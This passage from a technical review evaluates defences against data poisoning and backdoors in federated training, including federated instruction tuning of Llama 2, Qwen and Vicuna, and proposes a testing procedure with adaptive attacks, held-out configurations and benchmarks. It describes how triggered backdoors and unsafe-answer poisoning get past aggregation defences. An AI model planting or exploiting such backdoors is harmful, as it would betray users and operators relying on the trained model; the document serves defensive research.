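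Their measurements also raise doubts about the models. With plain averaging, perplexity is above 250,000, which is more than the number of words and word pieces in any of the three models' vocabularies, so a model that guessed at random would do better. FedGraph's perplexity of 353 is much lower but still poor. The abstract reports attack success rates below 10 per cent, yet on sentiment classification they range from 29 to 50 per cent. The rates are about as high without the trigger, so the backdoor probably didn't cause most of those errors.

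### Backdoors without malicious clients

FreqFed does much better in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), where the clients are honest but some have unknowingly collected poisoned examples from outside sources. Ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2 or Vicuna (itself a fine-tuned Llama) with rank-4 adapters. With a tenth of each affected client's data poisoned and no defence, the attack success rate was below 1 per cent when one client was affected and above 60 per cent when four were. Krum and FreqFed kept the rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected.

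Both studies tested FreqFed on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with four affected clients among ten, but got opposite results. Several differences could explain this. Zhao and colleagues used i.i.d. data, so the clean clients' updates should form a compact majority. Chen and colleagues gave clients different mixtures of short and long texts, poisoned half of each attacker's data and enlarged the malicious updates by a fifth. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

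Krum and FreqFed failed once more than half the clients held poisoned data. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which a tenth of the data on each of 25 clients is poisoned. Attack success stayed above 90 per cent in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger type with Krum or the median, and in 13 with trimmed mean, FreqFed or no defence. A defence cannot select clean clients when there are none, and this would be equally true for image classifiers. But on one dataset, with a writing style as the trigger, all four defences cut attack success from 99 per cent to about 20 per cent or less.

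ProtegoFed moves the filtering to the clients. Each client groups its training examples by the gradients they produce, and the server combines summaries of these groups into a common reference for clean data. Clients then discard examples that don't group with the reference. The attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations. ProtegoFed relies on clients that want to remove the poison, so Zhao and colleagues propose combining it with a defence against malicious clients.

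### How narrow the new tests are

| Study | Base models | Adapter rank | Clients | Clients with bad data | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 2 | 32 | 10, three per round; some tests with 50 or 100 | 30% | Unsafe answers |
| Tao and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 8 | 10, three per round | 20–50% | Unsafe answers |
| Chen and colleagues, FedGraph | Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral | 32 | 10, all in every round | 40% | Triggered answers |
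| Zhao and colleagues, some clients affected | Llama 2, Vicuna | 4 | 10 | 10–100% | Triggered answers |
| Zhao and colleagues, ProtegoFed | Nine, with 1 to 70 billion parameters | 4 | 25 | 100% in the main tests | Triggered answers |

The language-model studies no longer test on digit images, but they share other conventions. They usually use ten clients, and each study uses only one adapter rank. ProtegoFed covers the widest range of base models. The two studies of unsafe answers use three judges, including a reward model, but all three assess answers to the same 520 requests from AdvBench. With that many requests, a score near 26 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points. Krum's gain of 1.9 points over plain averaging on Llama 2 is no larger than this error.

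Plain averaging was vulnerable in all these studies, even though they used different models, ranks and types of attack, so it is probably vulnerable elsewhere when a fifth or more of the clients hold bad data. The evidence is weaker for smaller shares, since one affected client in ten had almost no effect in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

Older defences have worked on language models in some tests, so the claim that they fail there does not generalise. DnC and FLAME helped on Qwen against unsafe training data, and Krum and FreqFed stopped backdoors when most clients were clean. FLAME's results also depend on more than the base model. On the same Qwen model, it raised the MD-Judge score by 17 to 38 points in tests by Tao and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues found that it did little against most of the backdoors they tested.

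FedGraph's detection results may not hold if a different number of clients takes part. With three clients per round, as in the tests of unsafe answers, its graph would have at most three links, which provide very little information for telling an attacker from an unusual honest client.

Safety training after the last round depends on fewer features of the federation. Ye and colleagues applied it after plain averaging and after six older rules, and MD-Judge's score was between 82 and 88 per cent each time. It was 81 per cent with 50 clients and 82 per cent with 100. But they tested only Llama 2, and they didn't test backdoors. Training a model to refuse plainly harmful requests may not remove behaviour that appears only with a trigger. They also didn't measure how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

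## Testing a defence across configurations

In each case so far, changing a feature of the test changed the result. The table lists the main examples.

| Method | What the result relied on | Where it held | Where it changed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median and trimmed mean | Honest clients with similar data | i.i.d. data, or groups of matching clients | Dirichlet split with a small $\alpha$ | Defence looks too strong |
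| FLDetector | Predictable honest updates, and clients that return every round | MNIST, all clients in every round | FEMNIST, or random sampling | Defence looks too strong |
| FedRecover | Slow training | MNIST, 2,000 rounds of FedSGD | FEMNIST, 200 rounds of FedAvg | Defence looks too strong |
| FLTrust | Clean server data that cover every class well | Balanced sample of the clients' data | Most examples from one class | Defence looks too strong |
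| Trimmed mean against backdoors | Malicious updates with extreme values | One enlarged attack | Small updates over many rounds | Defence looks too strong |
| Plain average on phones | Attackers that the server rarely selects | 50 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round | Undefended server looks too safe |
| *A Little Is Enough* against the median | Nearly half the clients malicious | 24 attackers among 50 | 5 attackers among 50 | Attack looks too dangerous |
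| Distributed backdoor (DBA) | Attackers that all take part together | Attackers in every round | Random sampling | Attack looks too dangerous |
| DnC on language models | The base model | Llama 3.1, where it barely helped | Qwen2.5, where it helped | Defence looks too weak |

The changes for *A Little Is Enough* and for plain averaging come from calculations, and the others from experiments.

Most of these changes follow from how the method works. FLDetector predicts a client's update from its previous one, so anyone who knew that could have identified random sampling as a risk before testing. DnC is an exception, because nobody has explained why it helps on one language model but not another. Reasoning about the mechanism can greatly reduce the work of testing, but it can't replace the tests.

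The cases differ in who controls the feature. The operator chooses the training algorithm, the number of clients per round and any clean data at the server. The attacker chooses the attack, including whether to send one enlarged update or many small ones. Nobody chooses how much honest clients' data differ, and the server can't see it. A test for one deployment can therefore keep the operator's choices $o$ at their planned values, but it has to search over attacks $a$ and over a plausible range $U$ of the unknown features $u$:

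$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\;\min_{u \in U}\; R\big(d, a, (o, u)\big)$$

This is the earlier minimum over a region $\Omega$, restricted to what could happen in one system.

Some failures are easier to notice than others. When Dao and colleagues trained a model on FEMNIST without any attacker, median aggregation reached 54.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.8 per cent for plain averaging, so an operator would see that something was wrong. FLTrust with lopsided server data can appear to work well until someone attacks it, so only a test with an attack would reveal the problem.

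### A test procedure

The following steps would have caught most of the errors in the table:

1. State the intended deployment: who the clients are, how many take part per round, how they train, what the server knows and what the attacker can do.
2. Choose some development configurations and fix every setting of the defence on them.
3. Run the fixed defence on held-out configurations that differ in the features it relies on.
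4. Run plain averaging and a cheap alternative in the same configurations.
5. Use strong existing attacks and at least one attack built for the defence.
6. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, and report the worst result beside the average.

Suppose a team designs a filter for 20 hospitals that all take part in every round. The system uses FedAvg, at most three hospitals are malicious, and the server has no clean data. These settings rule out many tests. For example, each malicious hospital makes up 5 per cent of the clients, so a test with a malicious share of 1 per cent would be meaningless. Khan and colleagues describe similar links between settings, noting that a very large number of clients limits the share an attacker can control and that uneven data affects which metrics are suitable.

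Holding out a configuration is different from holding out examples. If a team tunes its filter on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and then reports accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, it has tested whether the model generalises to new images, but not whether the defence works in other configurations. FEMNIST might be a useful held-out configuration, because the differences between its clients come from real writers. If the team changes the filter in response to the FEMNIST result, FEMNIST becomes a development configuration and the team needs another held-out one.

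Data snooping is a related mistake, in which researchers develop a system using information they wouldn't have in practice. For example, they might choose a detection threshold after seeing which value stops the test attack. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) list data snooping among ten common pitfalls and check 30 security papers for them.

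Some adjustments are not data snooping. For example, Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for some defences on heterogeneous data because training converged slowly. An operator could do the same, because they can see that training is slow without knowing who is malicious.

Some of a defence's settings can't have the same value in every deployment. The typical length of an update depends on the model, so a clipping threshold that suits a small network may be useless on a large one. For such settings, the designers should fix a rule for computing the value. FLAME, for example, clips updates to their median length, which a server can calculate in any deployment where it can see individual updates. In the norm clipping that Zhang and colleagues tested, the experimenter picks the threshold.

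### Baselines and running time

The alternative in step 4 should be the simplest measure that might make the defence unnecessary. For FedRecover, it was retraining for the number of rounds in which the method would request exact updates. For a large phone system it would be norm clipping, and for a fine-tuned language model perhaps safety training after the last round. The team should tune the alternative as much as the new defence. If it tries 20 settings of its own filter, it should also try 20 clipping thresholds.

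A fair comparison also includes running time, but ratios can mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that on MNIST, DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging and DeepSight took 1.71 million times as long. If averaging takes a tenth of a millisecond per round, DnC takes less than a tenth of a second, which hardly matters, while DeepSight takes almost three minutes.

The ratios also depend on what the experimenter times. Zhang and colleagues report that FoolsGold takes 1,634 times as long as averaging. Dao and colleagues report 0.58 seconds per round for FoolsGold on FEMNIST and 0.35 for averaging, a ratio of 1.7. The times from Dao and colleagues may include fixed overhead that every rule has, or the two implementations may differ. Seconds per round, reported with the model size and number of clients, are more useful to an operator than either ratio.

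### Attacks built for the defence

Researchers studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model, encountered unreliable defences earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to attack each defence with full knowledge of how it works, because surviving older attacks shows little about how a defence will fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

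They also recommend simple checks on the attack itself. For example, an attacker who is allowed to change the input more should succeed more often, and one who can change it without limit should always succeed. If the measured success rates don't follow this pattern, something is wrong with the test.

In federated learning, the corresponding check concerns the number of malicious clients. An attacker with ten clients can do whatever it would have done with five and let the other five train honestly, so the damage from the best available attack can't shrink as the malicious share grows. Chen and colleagues found that backdoor success often fell when they increased the share, and concluded that a larger share doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. This is true of the attacks they ran, but the drops suggest that those attacks were poorly tuned for the larger shares or that the results were noisy,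 so they aren't a reason for an operator to assume the system is safe.

Developing a good adaptive attack takes more computing time in federated learning than it does for adversarial examples. An attacker can test a candidate input on a trained image classifier in a fraction of a second, but may need a complete training run to find out whether a method of poisoning a federated model works. Researchers can therefore try far fewer variants of an attack, so a defence that survives their best attempt has passed a weaker test.

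A team can reduce the computation needed by saving a partly trained model, trying many variants of the attack on it for a few rounds each, and running only the most harmful ones to the end. This works best with models saved at several stages, because an attack that does little to a finished model might still ruin one early in training.

### Random seeds and worst results

A few successful runs say little about rare failures. If a defence fails with probability $p$ in each run, it survives $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. With five successes and no failures, the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the data at the 95 per cent level is

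$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%$$

A team needs 29 runs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a defence's failure rate is below 10 per cent for one combination of settings. Few teams can do that many runs for every combination, but they can for the combinations that matter most to the claim.

Using the same seeds for the defence and the baseline reduces the number of runs needed to compare them. If each result has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If shared starting weights and a shared choice of clients give the two results a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.4 points, so a quarter as many pairs of runs give the same precision.

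The worst result needs a correction for chance, just as the best one does. If 15 attacks are equally harmful and each result has the same standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of 15 single runs will be about 3.5 points below the true value on average. The team should therefore use the first runs only to find the worst attack, then repeat that attack with new seeds and report the new results.

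### The cost of full coverage

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which they call FLPoison, has 15 attacks and 17 defences, or 255 pairs. Suppose a team wanted to test every pair with three training algorithms, three levels of heterogeneity, three datasets, three malicious fractions and three seeds. The number of runs would be

$$15 \times 17 \times 3^5 = 61{,}965$$

Testing all 61,965 combinations at one hour per run would take one graphics processor just over seven years. This is about 30 times the number of settings that Zhang and colleagues tested (2,040), even with the number of clients and the attack schedule held fixed. Testing three levels of each would raise the total to 557,685 combinations.

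Faster software shortens testing, but not enough to make the original grid practical. Dao and colleagues report that BackFed takes less than a seventh of the time FLPoison does when 100 clients train per round on CIFAR-10. Even with that speedup on every run, the original grid would take a year. Some attacks are also slow to run. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test, the attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as training without an attack, because it repeatedly runs Krum to find an update that Krum will accept.

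A team with one new defence doesn't need to test the other 16. But if it also tests plain averaging and one low-overhead alternative, the full grid for those three methods still requires 10,935 runs.

### Choosing what to vary

Changing one setting at a time from the intended deployment saves runs, but it can miss failures that occur only when two settings change together. For example, the impossibility result by Allouah and colleagues uses a parameter $B$ to describe disagreement among honest clients. A guarantee is possible only if the malicious fraction is below one third when $B = 1$, and below one sixth when $B = 2$. A deployment with 10 per cent malicious clients and $B = 1$ stays within the limit if either the fraction rises to 20 per cent or $B$ rises to 2, but not if both do.

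A better plan is to identify the assumption the defence relies on most, vary it over many levels, and cross it with the malicious fraction. Other settings can change one at a time. For the hospital filter, this could mean:

- five levels of heterogeneity crossed with three malicious fractions, which makes 15 configurations;
- two alternative datasets and two alternative training algorithms, tested one at a time, which makes four more.

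Testing these 19 configurations takes 1,026 runs with three methods, three seeds and six conditions (no attack, four existing attacks and one adaptive attack). That is about 9 per cent of the 10,935 runs in the full grid for three methods. One processor working at the same speed would need about six weeks.

The assumption a team should vary depends on the defence. If the defence compares clients with one another, the team should vary how much the clients' data differ. It should also split the data in more than one way, since FCJ and Dirichlet splits gave such different results for trimmed mean. For FLTrust, the team should vary the size, class balance and origin of the server's dataset. For a defence that needs a client's update from the previous round, it should vary the participation rate.

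The levels tested should extend past the point where the defence is expected to fail, given how it works. A team that finds no failure hasn't located the defence's limit and can't tell an operator how much margin there is. If the defence still works well beyond the predicted limit, the most likely reasons, all worth checking for before publication, are a weak attack, an error in the code or a wrong explanation of why the defence works.

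Tests should also include several malicious fractions, for the same reason. In a small test on MNIST with 50 clients, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 10 and then to 24. Average accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35 per cent with Krum but by only about 1 per cent with FLTrust and DnC. A test with only 5 attackers could not have shown this difference.

A subset chosen this way will miss failures that nobody would predict from their understanding of the mechanism, such as DnC's dependence on the base model. A team can guard against some of these by using part of its test runs on configurations drawn at random from the intended deployment. If a tenth of all such configurations caused a failure, 20 random draws would include at least one of them 88 per cent of the time.

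### Accuracy for classes and clients

A single accuracy figure weights each class by how often it occurs. If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the test examples and the model gets a share $a_c$ of them right, overall accuracy and the class mean are

$$\sum_c p_c\,a_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_c a_c$$

Overall accuracy and mean per-class accuracy are equal on a balanced test set. In the attacked CIFAR-10 run where Khan and colleagues had removed most examples of nine classes, overall accuracy was 48 per cent but the class mean was only 27 per cent. The one full class makes up 10/19 of the data, or 53 per cent, and the model classified 64.3 per cent of it correctly. For the class mean to be 27 per cent, the other nine classes must average about 23 per cent. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 45 per cent overall, close to the reported figure, and most of those correct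 predictions come from the full class.

Averages over clients can also hide large differences between them. When the attack on trimmed mean reduced FEMNIST accuracy to 66 per cent, most writers were below that average. A model with 96 per cent accuracy for four writers and 46 per cent for six would have the same average. If the clients were hospitals, most of them would have little reason to stay in the federation.

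Reporting the worst single client's accuracy isn't a good solution, because each client has few test examples. If a model's true accuracy for a writer is 66 per cent, its measured accuracy on 20 images will vary by about 11 points by chance. Among 300 such writers, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around 35 per cent, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them. The accuracy that nine tenths of clients reach or exceed is steadier, particularly if the team compares it with the same figure for an unattacked model.

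### Accuracy and attack success over time

The attack success rate (ASR) can swing from round to round, so the last round may be misleading. Chen and colleagues propose the mean and the variation over the last tenth of training. If $W$ is this set of rounds, they are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} \text{ASR}_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W}(\text{ASR}_t - \mu)^2}$$

An attack with an ASR of 60 per cent in every round of $W$ has the same mean as one that alternates between 20 and 100 per cent, but $\sigma$ is 0 for the first and 40 for the second. Ranking the attacks by last-round ASR would put the second far above or far below the first, depending on when training stops.

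Chen and colleagues' printed formula includes one round too many. With 2,000 rounds, it sums 201 values and divides by 200, so a constant ASR of 100 per cent comes out as 100.5 per cent. With 100 rounds, it would come out as 110 per cent. The error is trivial in long runs, but anyone using the formula for a short run should correct it.

The last tenth of rounds can also miss an attack entirely. If a backdoor works from round 500 to round 800 of 2,000 and then fades, its mean over the last tenth is near zero, but an operator who released the model in round 600 would have released the backdoor with it. BackFed's peak ASR and lifespan capture such an attack. $\sigma$ describes variation within one run, whose successive models are closely related, so it can't replace repeated runs with different seeds.

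### Combined scores and detectors

FLPoison's backdoor score adds relative accuracy to one minus the attack success rate. A defence that halves the model's accuracy and stops the backdoor scores 1.5, and so does one that preserves accuracy but lets the backdoor work half the time. Researchers should report both parts because very different defences can get the same score.

The score also depends on which method's accuracy is the denominator. On FEMNIST, RLR reached 27.9 per cent accuracy without an attack, and its ASR was 0.2 per cent. If an attack left its accuracy unchanged, dividing by RLR's own clean accuracy would give a score of almost 2. Dividing by plain averaging's 74.8 per cent would give 1.37, which better reflects that the model is wrong most of the time.

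A detector's error rates should be judged against the base rate, the share of updates that are malicious. Arp and colleagues list ignoring the base rate as one of their ten pitfalls. For example, a detector might catch 95 per cent of malicious updates and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest ones. If 20 per cent of clients are malicious, 83 per cent of the updates it flags are malicious. If 0.01 per cent are, as in the phone setting that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, it flags about 526 honest updates for each malicious one it catches.

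A detector needs to accept honest updates as well as catch malicious ones, but BackdoorIndicator often flagged honest updates when Dao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. Against three of five attacks, it caught at least 99 per cent of malicious updates, but only about 14 per cent of the updates it flagged were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15 per cent of all updates are malicious, so a server that rejected every update would do equally well. Dao and colleagues also report a false alarm rate of 99.1 per cent in rounds without attackers.

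### Three benchmarks as tools

Teams can take some of their test code from FLPoison, BackFed and Chen and colleagues' TFLlib. Each keeps different features fixed, so they suit different parts of the procedure. The table describes their published experiments.

| | FLPoison | BackFed | TFLlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 20 or 50, all in every round | 100 to 660,120, of which 10 to 100 per round | 100, ten per round |
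| Malicious share | 20% or 48%, with a small test of three shares | 10% | 1–10% |
| Other fixed features | Clean server data from the clients' distribution | No clean data at the server | FedAvg, no defence |
| Varied features | Training algorithm, heterogeneity, dataset | Attack schedule, trigger, dataset | Dataset, "ideal" or "practical" conditions |
| Main measures | Average accuracy and ASR | ASR late in the attack, peak, lifespan, accuracy without an attack | Mean and variation over the last tenth of training |

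FLPoison is the best of these for testing whether a defence depends on the training algorithm, but it can't show what happens when clients take part irregularly. BackFed can, although its fixed malicious share of ten per cent is implausible in its largest datasets. In its collection of tweets, 66,012 of the 660,120 accounts would be malicious.

BackFed's text and image results are hard to compare because the attacks differ as well as the tasks. In the text experiments, malicious clients poison all their examples and enlarge their updates, which they don't do in the main image experiments. The ASR on text stayed above 95 per cent for 200 rounds after the attack ended, but this doesn't show that language models are more vulnerable than image classifiers.

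TFLlib can simulate uneven data, slow devices and lost connections separately. The "practical" conditions in the published comparison combine all three, so readers can't tell from the results which of them weakens an attack. Testing every combination would take eight configurations instead of two. An operator with uneven data but reliable machines, such as a group of hospitals, could then see which results apply to it.

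A benchmark's fixed features can determine which defence performs best. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy against untargeted attacks in FLPoison, where the server has a clean dataset, but Dao and colleagues' threat model rules out such data for privacy reasons. The median was also among the best defences in FLPoison, with ten classes and at most 50 clients, but on FEMNIST, with 62 classes and 3,550 writers, it loses 21 points of accuracy even without an attack. An operator should therefore choose the benchmark whose fixed features match the deployment, rather than the one with the most attacks.

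### Overfitting to a benchmark

If a benchmark becomes popular, defences could become specialised to its configuration. FLPoison and BackFed both use a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$, train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and poison 20 images in each batch of 64 in their standard backdoor tests. A defence tuned on one has therefore been tuned to many of the other's settings, so success on both is less independent than it looks. Chen and colleagues encourage other researchers to adopt TFLlib's parameters so that results are easier to compare. This would make comparisons fairer, but it would also concentrate more research on one setting.

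Chance inflates the best result by a limited amount, even when many defences are compared. In the earlier example of equally good defences whose results vary by 2 points, the best of 20 looks 3.7 points better than it is, and the best of 1,000 looks about 6.5 points better. Deliberate tuning is a greater danger, because each team can study why the previous best defence did well and adjust its own method to the same dataset and split.

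Benchmark organisers could reduce this risk by publishing a range of configurations instead of a list. For each new submission, they would draw the split, the malicious share and the attack schedule at random from that range, and run the baseline on the same draws. Designers could still fit their methods to the whole range, but operators would want that if the range describes real deployments. Using different draws would add noise and make defences harder to compare, so the organisers would have to rerun older defences alongside new ones.

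A benchmark can't include the adaptive attack, because nobody can write an attack for a defence that doesn't exist yet. A high score on a fixed list of attacks shows that a defence passes the minimum test, but its designers still have to do step 5 themselves.

Shared code has a similar advantage and risk. When Dao and colleagues correct a bug in an attack's code, everyone who uses BackFed benefits, but an error in the library affects every paper that uses it. A team can protect itself by reproducing one published result in its original configuration before changing the settings.

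### Narrow defences with narrow claims

A defence can be worth using even if it works only in some settings. The impossibility result shows that no rule using only clients' messages can withstand every kind of heterogeneity, so a stronger defence needs extra information or a restricted setting. A federation of hospitals has stable membership, a company may have clean data, and a bank may know that some clients are honest. A defence that relies on such advantages will fail without them, and its designers can state this limit.

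For the hospital filter, a well-supported claim might read: "Under the five attacks tested, accuracy stays within 4 points of training without an attack when 15 to 30 institutions all take part in every round, at most 15 per cent of them are malicious, and the data is no more uneven than a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$." This is less impressive than "robust to poisoning", but another team can refute it with a single experiment, and an operator can see that it doesn't apply to training across phones.

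Readers can forget the conditions attached to a narrow claim and, for example, cite results from data centres as evidence about phones. An operator would also find it hard to check the hospital claim's limit on uneven data. Designers could replace it with a limit on something the server can measure, such as the spread of the updates, but then they would have to test whether attackers can distort that measurement.

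Conditions can also stop holding after deployment. Three malicious hospitals among 20 are exactly 15 per cent. If five honest hospitals lose their connection, the share rises to 20 per cent and the claim no longer applies to the system. The operator doesn't know which hospitals are malicious, but by assuming there are at most three, it can calculate that a round needs at least 20 participants and postpone any round with fewer.

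A narrow claim is also easier to test thoroughly. The team can leave out phones, random client sampling and shares of malicious clients above 15 per cent, and use the saved runs to test more kinds of uneven data, more seeds and a better adaptive attack within the stated limits.
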